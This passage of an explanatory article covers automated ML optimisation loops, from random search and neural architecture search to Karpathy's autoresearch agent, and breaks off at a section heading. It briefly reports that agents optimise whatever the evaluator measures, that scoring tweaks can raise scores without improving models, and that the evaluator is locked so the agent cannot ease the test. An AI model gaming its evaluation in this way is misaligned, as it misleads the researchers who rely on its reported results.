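# Automated optimisation loops in machine-learning research: what agent-run experiments gain inside a search space set by people

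## What the loop does and what people decide beforehand

An automated optimisation loop improves a machine-learning model by trial and error, with no person intervening between trials. A program proposes a change to the model's training, runs the training, reads a score, and keeps the change if the score improved. For years the proposals came from ordinary search algorithms, an approach called AutoML. In newer loops they come from an agent, a language model that edits files, runs programs and acts on the results without step-by-step instructions.

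The best-known of the newer loops is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), in which an agent works overnight on the training code of a small language model. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that some readers saw something close to AI that improves itself, while critics replied that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered part of AutoML, which Google and Microsoft had used for years. Who is right depends a good deal on how much of the improvement came from the agent's search and how much from Karpathy's decisions about what the agent could change, how to score the results and how long each run should last.

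### Why good settings take experiments

A neural network is a very long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. To train a language model, a program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's predictions with the text that actually follows, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

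Before training starts, someone has to choose the hyperparameters and the architecture. Hyperparameters are settings of the training process, such as the learning rate (the size of each update to the network) and the batch size (how much text goes into each update). The architecture is the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. One complete set of these choices is a configuration.

Calculus shows which way to adjust a model's parameters, but generally not how to change the learning rate or the number of layers. *A Collection of Quality Diversity Optimization Problems Derived from Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022) describes the function from configuration to final error as a black box, with no closed formula and usually no gradient, so finding the error for a configuration means training a model with it. The choices also interact, so a learning rate that suits a small network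 can ruin the training of a larger one. In their survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), Franceschi, Donini and colleagues note that searching by hand becomes infeasible with many hyperparameters.

These settings can matter a lot. In 2011, *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* attributed several recent advances in image classification to better configurations of existing techniques rather than new approaches to learning.

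### One pass through the loop

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a typical pass through a keep-or-discard loop. The agent picks one hypothesis, edits the code or settings to test it, and checks that the changed model stays within the limits on size and computation. Before the run, it writes its motivation, the relevant literature and the exact change into a log, which also serves as its memory. It then starts the training job, reads the score from the output and compares it with the current champion's. The changed version becomes the champion if its score is better; otherwise the agent goes back to the old one. Running one experiment at a time is slow, but it allows each result to be attributed to a single change.

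*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a system for aerospace control problems, also requires the agent to write down, before each run, a numerical result that would count as failure.

A keep-or-discard loop will reject two changes that help only in combination, because each fails when tested alone. An agent can avoid this by proposing the two together, but only if it has identified them as a possible combination.

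Before the first pass, people choose the starting point, a file that the agent may modify, a single testable metric, and a time limit for each experiment. Kahn lists the last three, following the analyst Janakiram MSV.

People define the search space, the set of all configurations or programs that the search may try, by specifying what may change, and they can do this very precisely. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives instructions for Karpathy's set-up that let the agent change the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that uses the loss to adjust the parameters), the batch size, the initial values of the parameters and the training loop. The agent may not install new software or change the data, the time budget, the scoring function or the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the short pieces, called tokens, that a language model reads.

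The evaluator, fixed code and data that the agent may read but not edit, turns each experiment into a score. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), a study of agents that modify a small vision-language model, found that the agent optimises whatever the protocol measures and that nothing inside the loop checks whether this is the intended target. Changes to scoring details can also improve the score as much as real improvements to the model. Parameter Golf was a public contest that OpenAI ran in spring 2026 for the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) found that feeding in the test text through a sliding window, which gives each token more preceding context, improved the score by 0.032 without changing the model, compared with a 0.166 improvement in the verified record over the whole contest.

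The training budget per trial influences which kind of model wins. Karpathy's loop gives each trial five minutes of training. A bigger network has more capacity but completes fewer updates in that time. The agent in *Large Discovery Models* (2026) inferred from its own log that more capacity helped until the number of updates became the bottleneck. The winner is the best model the loop could find for that length of time on that machine. Karpathy accepts that results from different machines are not comparable. The ranking might also change if each trial had five hours of training instead of five minutes.

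The starting point includes the initial program and any advice in the instructions. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested the effect of such advice in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They used ShinkaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs to improve a score, to pack circles into a square. It reached its developers' published result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. Six runs are not many, but an effect like this could easily go unnoticed in a comparison between two search methods.

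### The problem in symbols, and two simple searches

Write $c$ for a configuration, $C$ for the search space, and $f(c)$ for the score that $c$ would get on average over many runs, with lower scores better. The loop is an attempt to solve

$$\min_{c \in C} f(c)$$

when each look at $f$ costs a training run.

Grid search is the oldest systematic method. The researcher picks a few values for each setting and tries every combination, so five values for each of seven settings means 78,125 runs. Random search draws a value for each setting at random from its range and repeats this as many times as the budget allows.

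Random search beats grid search in most realistic cases. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) explains why with an example of nine trials and two settings, only one of which matters. A three-by-three grid tries three values of the important setting, three times each, while nine random draws try nine different values. The number of wasted grid trials grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant settings.

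Bergstra and Bengio trained small neural networks on eight image-classification tasks for which an earlier study had used grids averaging 100 trials. Random search over roughly the same seven hyperparameters matched or beat those grids with 8 trials. They then estimated how strongly each hyperparameter affected the result and found that between one and four mattered on any given task. The learning rate always mattered, while the others changed from task to task. A researcher who knew in advance which hyperparameters mattered could design a good grid, but researchers usually don't know.

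The arithmetic of random search is simple. If a fraction $p$ of the space is good enough, then $T$ independent draws hit that part at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^T.$$

If a target fills 1% of the space, 100 random draws have a 63% chance of hitting it at least once, and 300 draws have a 95% chance. For a given number of draws, the chance depends only on the share of the space the target fills, not on the number of settings.

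Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with an expert who combined grid search and judgement to choose 32 settings for deep belief networks, an older kind of multi-layer network. Random search matched the expert on four of seven data sets, did better on one and did worse on two. It remains the baseline that any more elaborate method should beat. Such methods include classical optimisers (search algorithms without a language model) such as TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES, which use earlier scores to choose the next trial.

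### Search shortfall, limit of the space, measurement error

Suppose the search returns a configuration $\hat{c}$, and let $f^*$ be the best score that any solution could reach under the same budget and evaluator, whether or not it lies in $C$. The distance between them splits into two parts:

$$f(\hat{c}) - f^* = \Big[f(\hat{c}) - \min_{c \in C} f(c)\Big] + \Big[\min_{c \in C} f(c) - f^*\Big].$$

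The left bracket is the search shortfall, the gap between what the search found and the best member of $C$. A better algorithm, a better agent or more trials can shrink it. The right bracket is the limit of the space, the gap between the best member of $C$ and the best solution anywhere. Only changing $C$ can shrink this second gap.

In an invented example, two teams tune a small language model, and the best achievable score is 0.93, where lower is better. The first team keeps an old architecture and tries all 20 of the learning rates it allows, so it finds the best score in its space, 1.00. The second team also lets the architecture vary, which gives it thousands of configurations. The best of these scores 0.95, and one in twenty scores 0.98 or lower. The team draws 60 at random. The chance that at least one of them scores 0.98 or lower is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, and we assume in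 the table that one does.

| | Search shortfall | Limit of the space | Distance from 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect search, poor space | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random search, good space | at most 0.03 | 0.02 | at most 0.05 |

The second team used three times as many trials, but with only 20 random draws it would still reach 0.98 or better about 64% of the time. Its advantage depends on good configurations being reasonably common. If only one in a thousand beat the first team's 1.00, 60 random draws would find one about 6% of the time, and the first team's narrow space would usually give the better result.

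Bergstra and Bengio saw this trade-off when they added choices about how to preprocess the images. Random search then needed 32 trials to beat the earlier grid searches consistently, up from 8, because many ways of preprocessing worsen the results. With 64 or more trials, the wider space gave better results than the narrow one.

A more recent case comes from mathematics, where Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods. One samples many programs from a language model and keeps the best, and the other prompts the model again with some earlier programs that ran successfully. On one problem, a bound known as the uncertainty inequality, all three methods improved the known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, as did AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system similar to ShinkaEvolve. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem by hand, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods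 reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large.

Three quite different searches tied both before and after people changed the formulation, and that change moved the result. This doesn't cleanly measure the limit of the search space, because the new formulation covered more functions and was also easier to optimise. The searches don't tie on every problem. When the task was to find how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 and the other methods reached between 402 and 438, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge built in.

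The loop measures $y = f(c) + \varepsilon$ rather than the true value $f(c)$. The measurement error $\varepsilon$ comes from the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run), the limited amount of validation data, and sometimes bugs. This error leads the loop to keep changes that do nothing, and it makes the winner look better than it is. If the same configuration is run 60 times and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.005, the lowest score will on average be about 0.012 below the true value, which looks like an improvement even though the configuration hasn't changed.

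Gideoni and colleagues saw this happen in searches for scaffolds, programs that combine several calls to a language model, to answer competition mathematics questions. The searches picked scaffolds by their accuracy on a small validation set. On the following year's questions, accuracy fell by more than 10%, compared with about 5% for a hand-made majority vote. The newer questions were probably harder, which could explain the 5% drop but hardly the rest. The usual defence is a held-out test set, which is used only for the final score and never to choose between changes.

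Bugs can distort results far more than random seeds do. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) analysed 10,469 experiments in which two agents designed models to detect collisions in dashcam video. One fault in the evaluation code loaded the wrong split of the data, so 8,730 experiments were scored on contaminated test data. Two others made the code silently ignore parts of the configuration, so scores were recorded under the wrong configurations. The best average precision, an accuracy measure where higher is better, rose in jumps from 0.8478 to 0.9245 as people repaired four such faults. Li concludes that most of the apparent convergence over the full campaign came from the repairs.

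### Bits per byte

Karpathy's loop and Parameter Golf both use bits per byte as their score: the average number of bits a language model needs to encode a byte of unseen text. (A byte is the basic unit of stored text, one per letter in plain English.) Prediction and compression are two sides of the same thing here. If a model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, an ideal code built on the model spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on that token. Adding up over the text and dividing by its length in bytes gives

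$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p_t}{B} = \frac{N}{B} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2},$$

where $B$ is the number of bytes, $N$ the number of tokens, and $L$ the average loss per token in nats, the natural-logarithm unit that training programs normally report. Dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ turns nats into bits. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trained language models on Polish texts from before 1918, gives a worked case: 2.6726 nats per token, at 3.356 bytes per token, comes to 1.149 bits per byte.

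Loss per token is simpler than bits per byte, but it can't be used to compare models with different tokenizers. Parameter Golf started with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, which averaged about 2.4 bytes each, and many entrants moved to 8,192 tokens averaging about 3.7 bytes. If two models, one with each vocabulary, both score 1.1 bits per byte, their losses per token are about 1.8 and 2.8 nats. Both encode the same text in the same number of bits, but the first looks far better per token because it makes more predictions, each of them easier. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) points out that the number of bytes depends only on the raw text, so it stays the same whatever the tokenizer.

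*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although people often call it independent. The paper tests untrained models, which spread their guesses evenly over the vocabulary and so have a loss of $\log_2 V$ bits per token for a vocabulary of size $V$. With the Parameter Golf figures, that is 10/2.4, or about 4.2 bits per byte, for the small vocabulary, and 13/3.7, or about 3.5, for the larger one. Neither model has learned anything, but the one with the larger vocabulary scores much better because its tokenizer has already captured some of the regularities of the text.

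The objection matters only when the tokenizer may change. Karpathy's loop holds it fixed, so $N/B$ is constant and ranking by bits per byte gives the same order as ranking by loss per token. Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at one 24-layer network trained with 85 different tokenizers, and bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in task scores on each of four standard benchmarks.

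### How much freedom the search gets

Loops differ most in how much of the work people leave open, and three levels are worth keeping apart.

In configuration-level search, agents may change only listed settings. In Li's dashcam system, a large example, the agents filled in a structured form with six options for the pretrained network that extracts features from the video, five for the part that processes them over time, four ways of pooling the results, three loss functions, and so on. This makes 108,000 discrete combinations, before counting the continuous settings. A classical optimiser can search such a space too, so it can be compared directly with an agent. Late in the campaign, Li's agents went slightly beyond the original options by proposing to join three feature extractors together.

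In code-level search, the agent may rewrite the training program while the evaluator stays fixed. In Karpathy's loop, the standard example, the search space is every training program that runs on the available software within five minutes, which is too many to list. The space itself therefore probably doesn't limit the results much. The search shortfall is the greater worry, because an agent that is free to write anything can still try very little. *Edits Without Abilities* reports that the search narrowed early. One of the larger runs tried about four families of edits in 25 passes, and the bigger budgets went mostly on refining and confirming ideas the agent already had. The paper recommends that the agent propose two or three qualitatively different families before committing to one, and that a person pick one or redirect the agent.

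People doing open-ended research also have to find the question, the method and the measure of success. A loop set to minimise bits per byte uses that measure without testing whether it is fair. In their own paper, Schaeffer and Koyejo asked whether it was fair, invented a test for it, and proved that no measure can have all three of the properties one would want when comparing tokenizers. They had no score at the start that would have risen as they got closer to that result.

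Some developers of program-writing systems call them open-ended because a program can in principle express anything. Gideoni and colleagues call this a confined open-endedness, since the problem formulation, the expert knowledge in the prompt and the evaluation usually come from people and stay fixed throughout. The distinction depends on what the set-up leaves open, not on the agent's ability. An agent that rewrote the uncertainty inequality on its own, as Gideoni and colleagues did by hand, would have gone a step beyond code-level search.

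## Neural architecture search, 2016 to 2021: how much the search space contributed

Neural architecture search uses a program to choose a network's layers and connections. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), its modern revival began with an experiment at Google. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. They then trained and tested those networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes.

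### A network that proposes networks

The controller writes an architecture as a list of choices, each depending on the ones before it. For every layer, it picks the height, width and number of filters (small patterns that the layer slides across the image), with four options for each. It also picks which earlier layers feed into the new one. For a 15-layer network, the filter choices alone allow $64^{15}$ designs, or about $10^{27}$.

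A trial consisted of building the proposed network, training it from scratch with 50 passes through 45,000 images, and measuring its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward $R$ was the cube of the best accuracy over the last five passes. Cubing widens the differences between good networks. For example, the cubes of 94% and 95% are nearly three points apart.

The controller learns from the rewards alone, a method called reinforcement learning. After a batch of $m$ networks, its parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

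$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_{k,t}\mid a_{k,1},\dots,a_{k,t-1};\theta),$$

where $a_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th choice in network $k$ and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. If a network beats that average, every choice in it becomes a little more likely next time, and if it falls short, every choice becomes less likely. A bad choice inside a good network gets the same credit as the rest, so the controller needs a lot of networks to sort out which choices helped.

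Zoph and Le trained 12,800 candidate networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). One survey reports that this took two weeks and a later Google paper reports 28 days, so the search used between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days.

The first search, over filters and connections, gave an error of 5.50%. When the controller could also choose the stride (how far a filter moves at each step), the error rose to 6.01%. The wider space contained every network in the narrower one, so the search must have fallen further short of the best network available. Zoph and Le then added two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at positions they chose, and had the controller design layers in blocks of three. These changes brought the error down to 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered it to 3.65%.

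The two best human designs in the comparison, both versions of a network called DenseNet, had error rates of 3.74% and 3.46%. The search had therefore roughly matched the human designs, but the last 0.82 percentage points of improvement came from a change that the controller hadn't proposed.

### Searching for one small cell

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) noticed that good hand-made networks repeat the same motif many times. Instead of searching over whole networks, they fixed the outer structure themselves and searched only for the motif, which they called a cell. The final network stacks copies of two cells, one that keeps the size of the image and one that halves it.

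The controller builds a cell in five steps. In each step, it picks two earlier results, an operation to apply to each, and whether to add or concatenate the two outputs. Zoph and colleagues selected the 13 available operations because they were common in the literature on image networks. A cell found on small images also works in a bigger network for large images, so the compute-intensive part of the search can run on CIFAR-10.

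This search took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. Its best large network, NASNet-A, had an error of 2.40%, against 2.56% for the best hand-designed network. Both were trained with cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image. Without cutout, the same NASNet-A had an error of 2.97%, so cutout reduced its error by 0.57 percentage points, more than three times its 0.16-point lead over the hand-designed network.

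Most of the remaining computation went into training every candidate from scratch, and the search discarded each candidate's parameters after one measurement. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which avoids this repeated training. ENAS represents the search space as one large graph that contains every candidate network, and all of these networks share one set of parameters. The search alternates between training the shared parameters on networks that the controller samples and training the controller on the accuracy its samples get with those parameters. Finding a cell took 11.5 hours on one GPU. The resulting network had an error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for a NASNet-A of similar size.

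Pham and colleagues also used ENAS to search for whole networks. In that space of $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ designs, it found a network with an error of 4.23% and 21.3 million parameters. In the cell space of $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ designs, it found one with an error of 3.54% and 4.6 million parameters. Neither result used cutout. The same search method found a smaller and more accurate network after people had ruled out all but a tiny fraction of the possible designs.

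Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, dropped the controller as well. For each connection in the cell they listed eight operations and, instead of choosing one, computed a weighted mixture of all eight:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\, o(x).$$

The weights $\alpha$ are continuous, so the program can use calculus to work out which way to move them. It alternates between adjusting the network's parameters to lower the loss on the training data and adjusting $\alpha$ to lower the loss on the validation data. At the end it keeps only the operations with the largest weights and trains the resulting network from scratch. DARTS reached an error of 2.76% after about four GPU-days of search, plus one GPU-day to choose the best of four runs.

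ENAS and DARTS get most of their speed from using less compute per trial rather than from searching a smaller space. But both need a space in which every candidate fits inside one graph, and both kept the cell and the outer structure set by hand.

### Random search in the same space

If designers had filled the cell space with good networks, random search should do well there. Earlier papers had hardly tested this. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random architecture from each space, and Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 24 random architectures.

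*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested two versions of random search in the DARTS search space, with a budget close to that of DARTS. The simpler version used early stopping. It trained every random architecture for one pass through the data, then gave the best quarter four times as much training, and so on up to 300 passes. It tried more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days. The other version shared parameters between architectures, as ENAS does, but sampled the architectures at random instead of using a controller.

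| Search | What it could vary | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, final network | Whole network | 11,200 to 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet-A, small version | Cell, 13 operations | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS | Cell, 5 operations | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | Cell, 8 operations | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with early stopping | Same as DARTS | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared parameters | Same as DARTS | 9.7 | 2.85% |

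The last three rows are the fairest to compare because each is an average over ten random seeds. The compute listed for ENAS covers one search, while the figures for DARTS and shared-parameter random search cover four searches and the choice among them. DARTS still beat the better random search by 0.07 points. When Li and Talwalkar repeated that random search five more times, the results averaged 2.92% and went as high as 3.00%, so the true gap is probably nearer 0.14 points. On Penn Treebank, a small language-modelling benchmark, random search with shared parameters beat DARTS in one run and lost to it in another.

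Li and Talwalkar's random search also relied on human effort. Over several rounds they trained the shared parameters for longer, changed the training settings and enlarged the network, and the average error of the chosen architectures fell from 3.45% to 3.03%. They also checked 12 papers on new search methods from the leading conferences since 2018 and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

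*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes random search as often matching or beating structured methods on a fixed budget. The reason it gives is that only a few settings matter, but this is mainly an argument against grid search.

### Random architectures and the training recipe

Random search is still a search, because it tries many architectures and keeps the best. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes it from random sampling, which draws one architecture and returns it untested. Random sampling therefore measures how much the search space contributes without any search.

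Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image data sets. For each method, they drew eight random architectures from its search space, ran the search eight times, and trained all 16 networks with that method's training code. They then computed how much better the average searched network performed than the average random one.

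On CIFAR-10, the largest gain of searched networks over random ones was 0.69 percentage points, and ENAS gained almost nothing. Gains reached nearly 3% on CIFAR-100, a harder data set with 100 classes, but ENAS lost more than 3% there. The searched networks did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 pairs of method and data set, and only PDARTS did better on all five data sets.

They then held the architectures fixed and changed the training. Eight random networks from the DARTS space gained over three percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with the fullest recipe instead of the plainest. The fullest recipe added cutout and other tricks, trained for 1,500 epochs instead of 600, and widened the networks. (Widening is arguably a change of architecture, but the search could not have made it.) The best of the eight reached 98.15% accuracy, a quarter of a percentage point below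 the record at the time.

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space with the usual DARTS recipe. Their accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The published DARTS result was 97.24%, within one standard deviation of this average. Changing only the random seed moved a network's accuracy by 0.13 percentage points on average and by as much as 0.39, so the narrow spread is partly due to chance. Using a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the average by only 0.18 points. The hand-designed wiring around the operations mattered more than the operations the search chose.

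Much of the success these papers attributed to search therefore came from the search space and the training recipe, both chosen before the search began. In terms of the earlier decomposition, the designers had brought the limit of the space close to the best known result and made the search shortfall small for nearly any architecture in the space.

Search can still be useful. NAS-Bench-101 is a collection of architectures whose accuracies researchers have already measured, so the best one is known. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), random search over 2,000 of its models reached 93.66% accuracy on average, while the best available model had 94.18%, so a better search could gain about half a point. That is not trivial at accuracies like these, since the best of Yang and colleagues' 214 networks made about 18% fewer errors than the average one.

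The controls also don't cover the big early searches, since Yang and colleagues tested only methods that took less than four GPU-days. Zoph and Le's controller beat random search on Penn Treebank, in a much looser search space than the later cell-based ones. In the NASNet space, Zoph and colleagues found reinforcement learning more than one point better than random search, but they measured this after only 20 passes of training. Short trials can be misleading, as when Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS four times and the architecture that ranked first after 100 passes ranked last after 600.

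The contributions of the search space and the search are also harder to separate than the controls suggest. When Zoph and colleagues designed their cell space, they drew on the cell that the 2016 controller had found for language, so a little of the designers' knowledge came from an earlier search.

### AutoML-Zero: starting from arithmetic

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, took the expert knowledge out of the search space to see what search could do without it. They searched for entire learning algorithms. Each candidate is a program with three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction, and use the correct answer to update the memory. The programs use 65 mathematical operations, most of them familiar from high school, and the list excludes derivatives and every machine-learning concept.

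The evolutionary search starts with a population of empty programs. It repeatedly takes the best of a small random group, copies it with a random change, and removes the oldest program from the population. For fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one program in ten million did as well as the standard method, even with the program length fixed and only the necessary operations allowed. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that problem, and its advantage grew as the problems got harder. On data generated by a small neural network, random search found nothing, while evolution found a two-layer network together with backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how to adjust the parameters. Real and colleagues had, however, limited the search to operations that such networks use.

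The main experiment used the long list of operations and ran 10,000 search processes in parallel, each on one ordinary processor core. At the reported speed of at least 2,000 programs per second per core, the usual five-day run would cover roughly ten trillion programs. The task was to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images. The best evolved algorithm scored 84.06%, against 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same total computation. It also outperformed the network on three other data sets. Its components included noise added to the input, normalised gradients and a form of weight averaging, all of which were already known.

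Beating a two-layer network was a modest result by the standards of 2020. The search space couldn't express convolution, the basic operation of image networks, and deep networks were very hard to reach because programs processed one example at a time and had no loops. People had still chosen the three-part structure, the operations and the small practice tasks. They also had to untangle the winning code by hand, because an expression that produced a good learning rate on the practice tasks by chance would fail on others. The search contributed a great deal once expert knowledge was taken out of the space, but most of it went into rediscovering what experts could have supplied.

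### Primer: starting from the Transformer

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) kept the wide search space but began from a good design. Its candidates were programs that define the repeated block of a language model using low-level operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Of random programs as long as a Transformer block, 78% could not train for more than five minutes before becoming numerically unstable. The search therefore started with a population of copies of the Transformer, the architecture on which modern language models build, and modified them through evolution.

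As in Karpathy's loop, each candidate trained for a fixed time, here 24 hours on one of Google's TPU chips, and was scored on its prediction error at the end. Dropping weak candidates early and training the rest for seven hours cut the average training time to 1.1 chip-hours. For about 25,000 candidates, the total is roughly 27,500 chip-hours, or a little over three years on a single chip.

Two changes accounted for most of the gain. The Transformer passes many of its internal values through a function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Primer squares the result:

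$$\text{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \max(0,x)^2.$$

The other change is a small convolution inside attention, the part of the model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The convolution blends each token's values with those of the two tokens before it.

On the small models used in the search, Primer reached the Transformer's final quality at least 1.7 times as fast. At 537 million parameters, the original T5, a well-known Google model, needed 4.2 times as much computation as Primer, but a version of T5 with the best improvements people had found needed only twice as much. The second comparison is the better measure of what the search added. So and colleagues warn that, at a fixed model size, anyone can inflate such ratios by training the baseline for longer than necessary. In language models that fill in masked words, Primer did no better than the improved Transformer.

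People had fixed the tokenizer, the optimiser and the rest of the training process, and they also chose which of the search's changes to keep. The winning program multiplied some values by −1.12, which had no effect, and shared some parameters in a way that generally hurt performance. After the search, So and colleagues tested the changes one by one in two codebases and recommended only the squared ReLU and the convolution. Mathematicians and engineers had studied squared activations before, but hardly anyone had used them in Transformers. Squaring the ReLU takes one line of code, and people training small language models later adopted it.

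## Karpathy's autoresearch: a language model edits one training file overnight

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees and a former head of AI at Tesla, released *autoresearch*. Like Primer's search, it changes a working program and trains each version for a fixed time, but a language model chooses the changes instead of making them at random. It runs on a single graphics card. The training code is a cut-down version of *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a compact program for building a small chatbot from scratch. According to Kahn, the model and its training process take up 630 lines of Python.

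### Three files and a five-minute clock

Only three files in autoresearch matter. `prepare.py`, which stays fixed, downloads the text, trains the tokenizer, feeds data to the model and computes the score. `train.py` contains the network, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may rewrite any part of it. `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English and is the file a person edits. Karpathy kept the supplied instructions bare and expected users to look for wording that speeds up the research.

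*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the starting network has about 50 million parameters in eight layers and that each update uses 524,288 tokens. The agent works on its own branch in git, a program that records versions of files. It edits `train.py`, commits the new version, trains for five minutes and reads the validation bits per byte. If the score falls, the agent keeps the commit; otherwise, it resets the file. According to Karpathy's release post, quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the commits accumulate as the agent finds better settings, so by morning the branch holds only the successes. Crashing or running out of memory normally counts as a failure, though the instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* let the agent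 fix an obvious bug and try again.

Keeping all edits in one file makes them easy for a person to review. The fixed scoring file stops the agent from lowering the score by making the test easier, but it also stops the agent from changing the training text, the tokenizer and the length of the passages. The agent can change anything in `train.py`, including the random seed, which it did change at one point.

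The time limit covers training but not start-up, which allows about 12 trials an hour, or 100 in a night. It also makes very different changes comparable, but favours those that help early in training. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, measured this bias in 613 runs of a training loop derived from autoresearch, most on an A100, which is older and slower than Karpathy's H100. The table gives the average increase in bits per byte from each of three changes, where higher is worse.

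| Change | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch doubled, from 262,144 to 524,288 tokens | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| Depth raised from 6 layers to 8 | 0.111 | 0.057 | 0.018 |
| Width setting raised from 48 to 72 | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.006 |

The two-minute figures come from one run per configuration and the others from five. All three penalties shrink quickly as runs get longer, and the ranking of whole configurations changes too. A keep-or-discard search with ten-minute runs selected a six-layer network that scored 1.090, ahead of an eight-layer one at 1.096. After 60 minutes the eight-layer network was ahead, at 0.975 against 0.982. A configuration that ranked last of four on the A100 GPU ranked second on an L40S.

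The choice of batch size follows the same pattern. Nanochat's *Leaderboard* records that Karpathy doubled the batch to about a million tokens in February 2026, because a 26-layer model that trained for nearly three hours did better that way. In March the agent halved the batch for its five-minute runs, and each choice was probably right for the run it was made for.

The blog The New Guard ran the loop on a laptop, and its results give an idea of how much the hardware matters. With 24 gigabytes of memory instead of the H100's 80, an eight-layer network completed only 23 updates, so the agent started from a four-layer one that completed 2,215. On the H100, the agent added a ninth layer. Over 127 trials on the laptop, the agent tried many ideas from the research literature, and nearly all of them made the score worse, often because they slowed the updates down. One of the best late changes shortened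 the span of earlier text available to most layers from 1,024 tokens to 256, which raised the number of updates from 970 to 1,049.

### What the agent changed overnight

The chart that Karpathy published with the release covers 83 trials, of which the agent kept 15. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* gives the scores from two session reports. In one, the agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9773 bits per byte in 89 trials, and in the other from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in 126. The agent began the longer session by applying the best changes from the earlier one and spent most of the night on new ideas, so the 0.9697 reflects the work of both nights. At that score, the model needs 2.8% fewer bits to encode the same text, after about ten and a half hours of training on one card.

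The next table sorts the main changes from these sessions and adds two from a longer run on nanochat. The last column shows whether each change altered one of the 14 named settings that Ferreira and colleagues extracted automatically from `train.py`. A classical optimiser can tune those settings without writing code.

| Kind | Change | One of the 14 settings? |
|---|---|---|
| Training setting | Batch halved to 262,144 tokens | Yes |
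| Training setting | Warmup over the first 5% of training | Yes |
| Architecture | Ninth layer | Yes |
| Architecture | Four short-range attention layers before each long-range one, instead of three | Yes, as a new option |
| Architecture | Base of the position encoding raised to 200,000 | No |
| Architecture | Multiplier added inside attention | No |
| Other code | Weight decay on parameters that had none | No |
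| Other code | Different scale for the initial parameters | No |

Warmup raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and weight decay pulls parameters slightly toward zero at every update. The position encoding represents how far apart two tokens are, and its base is a constant set in the code.

So about half of these changes needed no code, including halving the batch size, which adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports as the biggest gain. That gain is almost certainly real, because Chavarro Polania's experiments found a large effect in the same direction with five seeds per configuration.

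### How lucky the best of a hundred trials is

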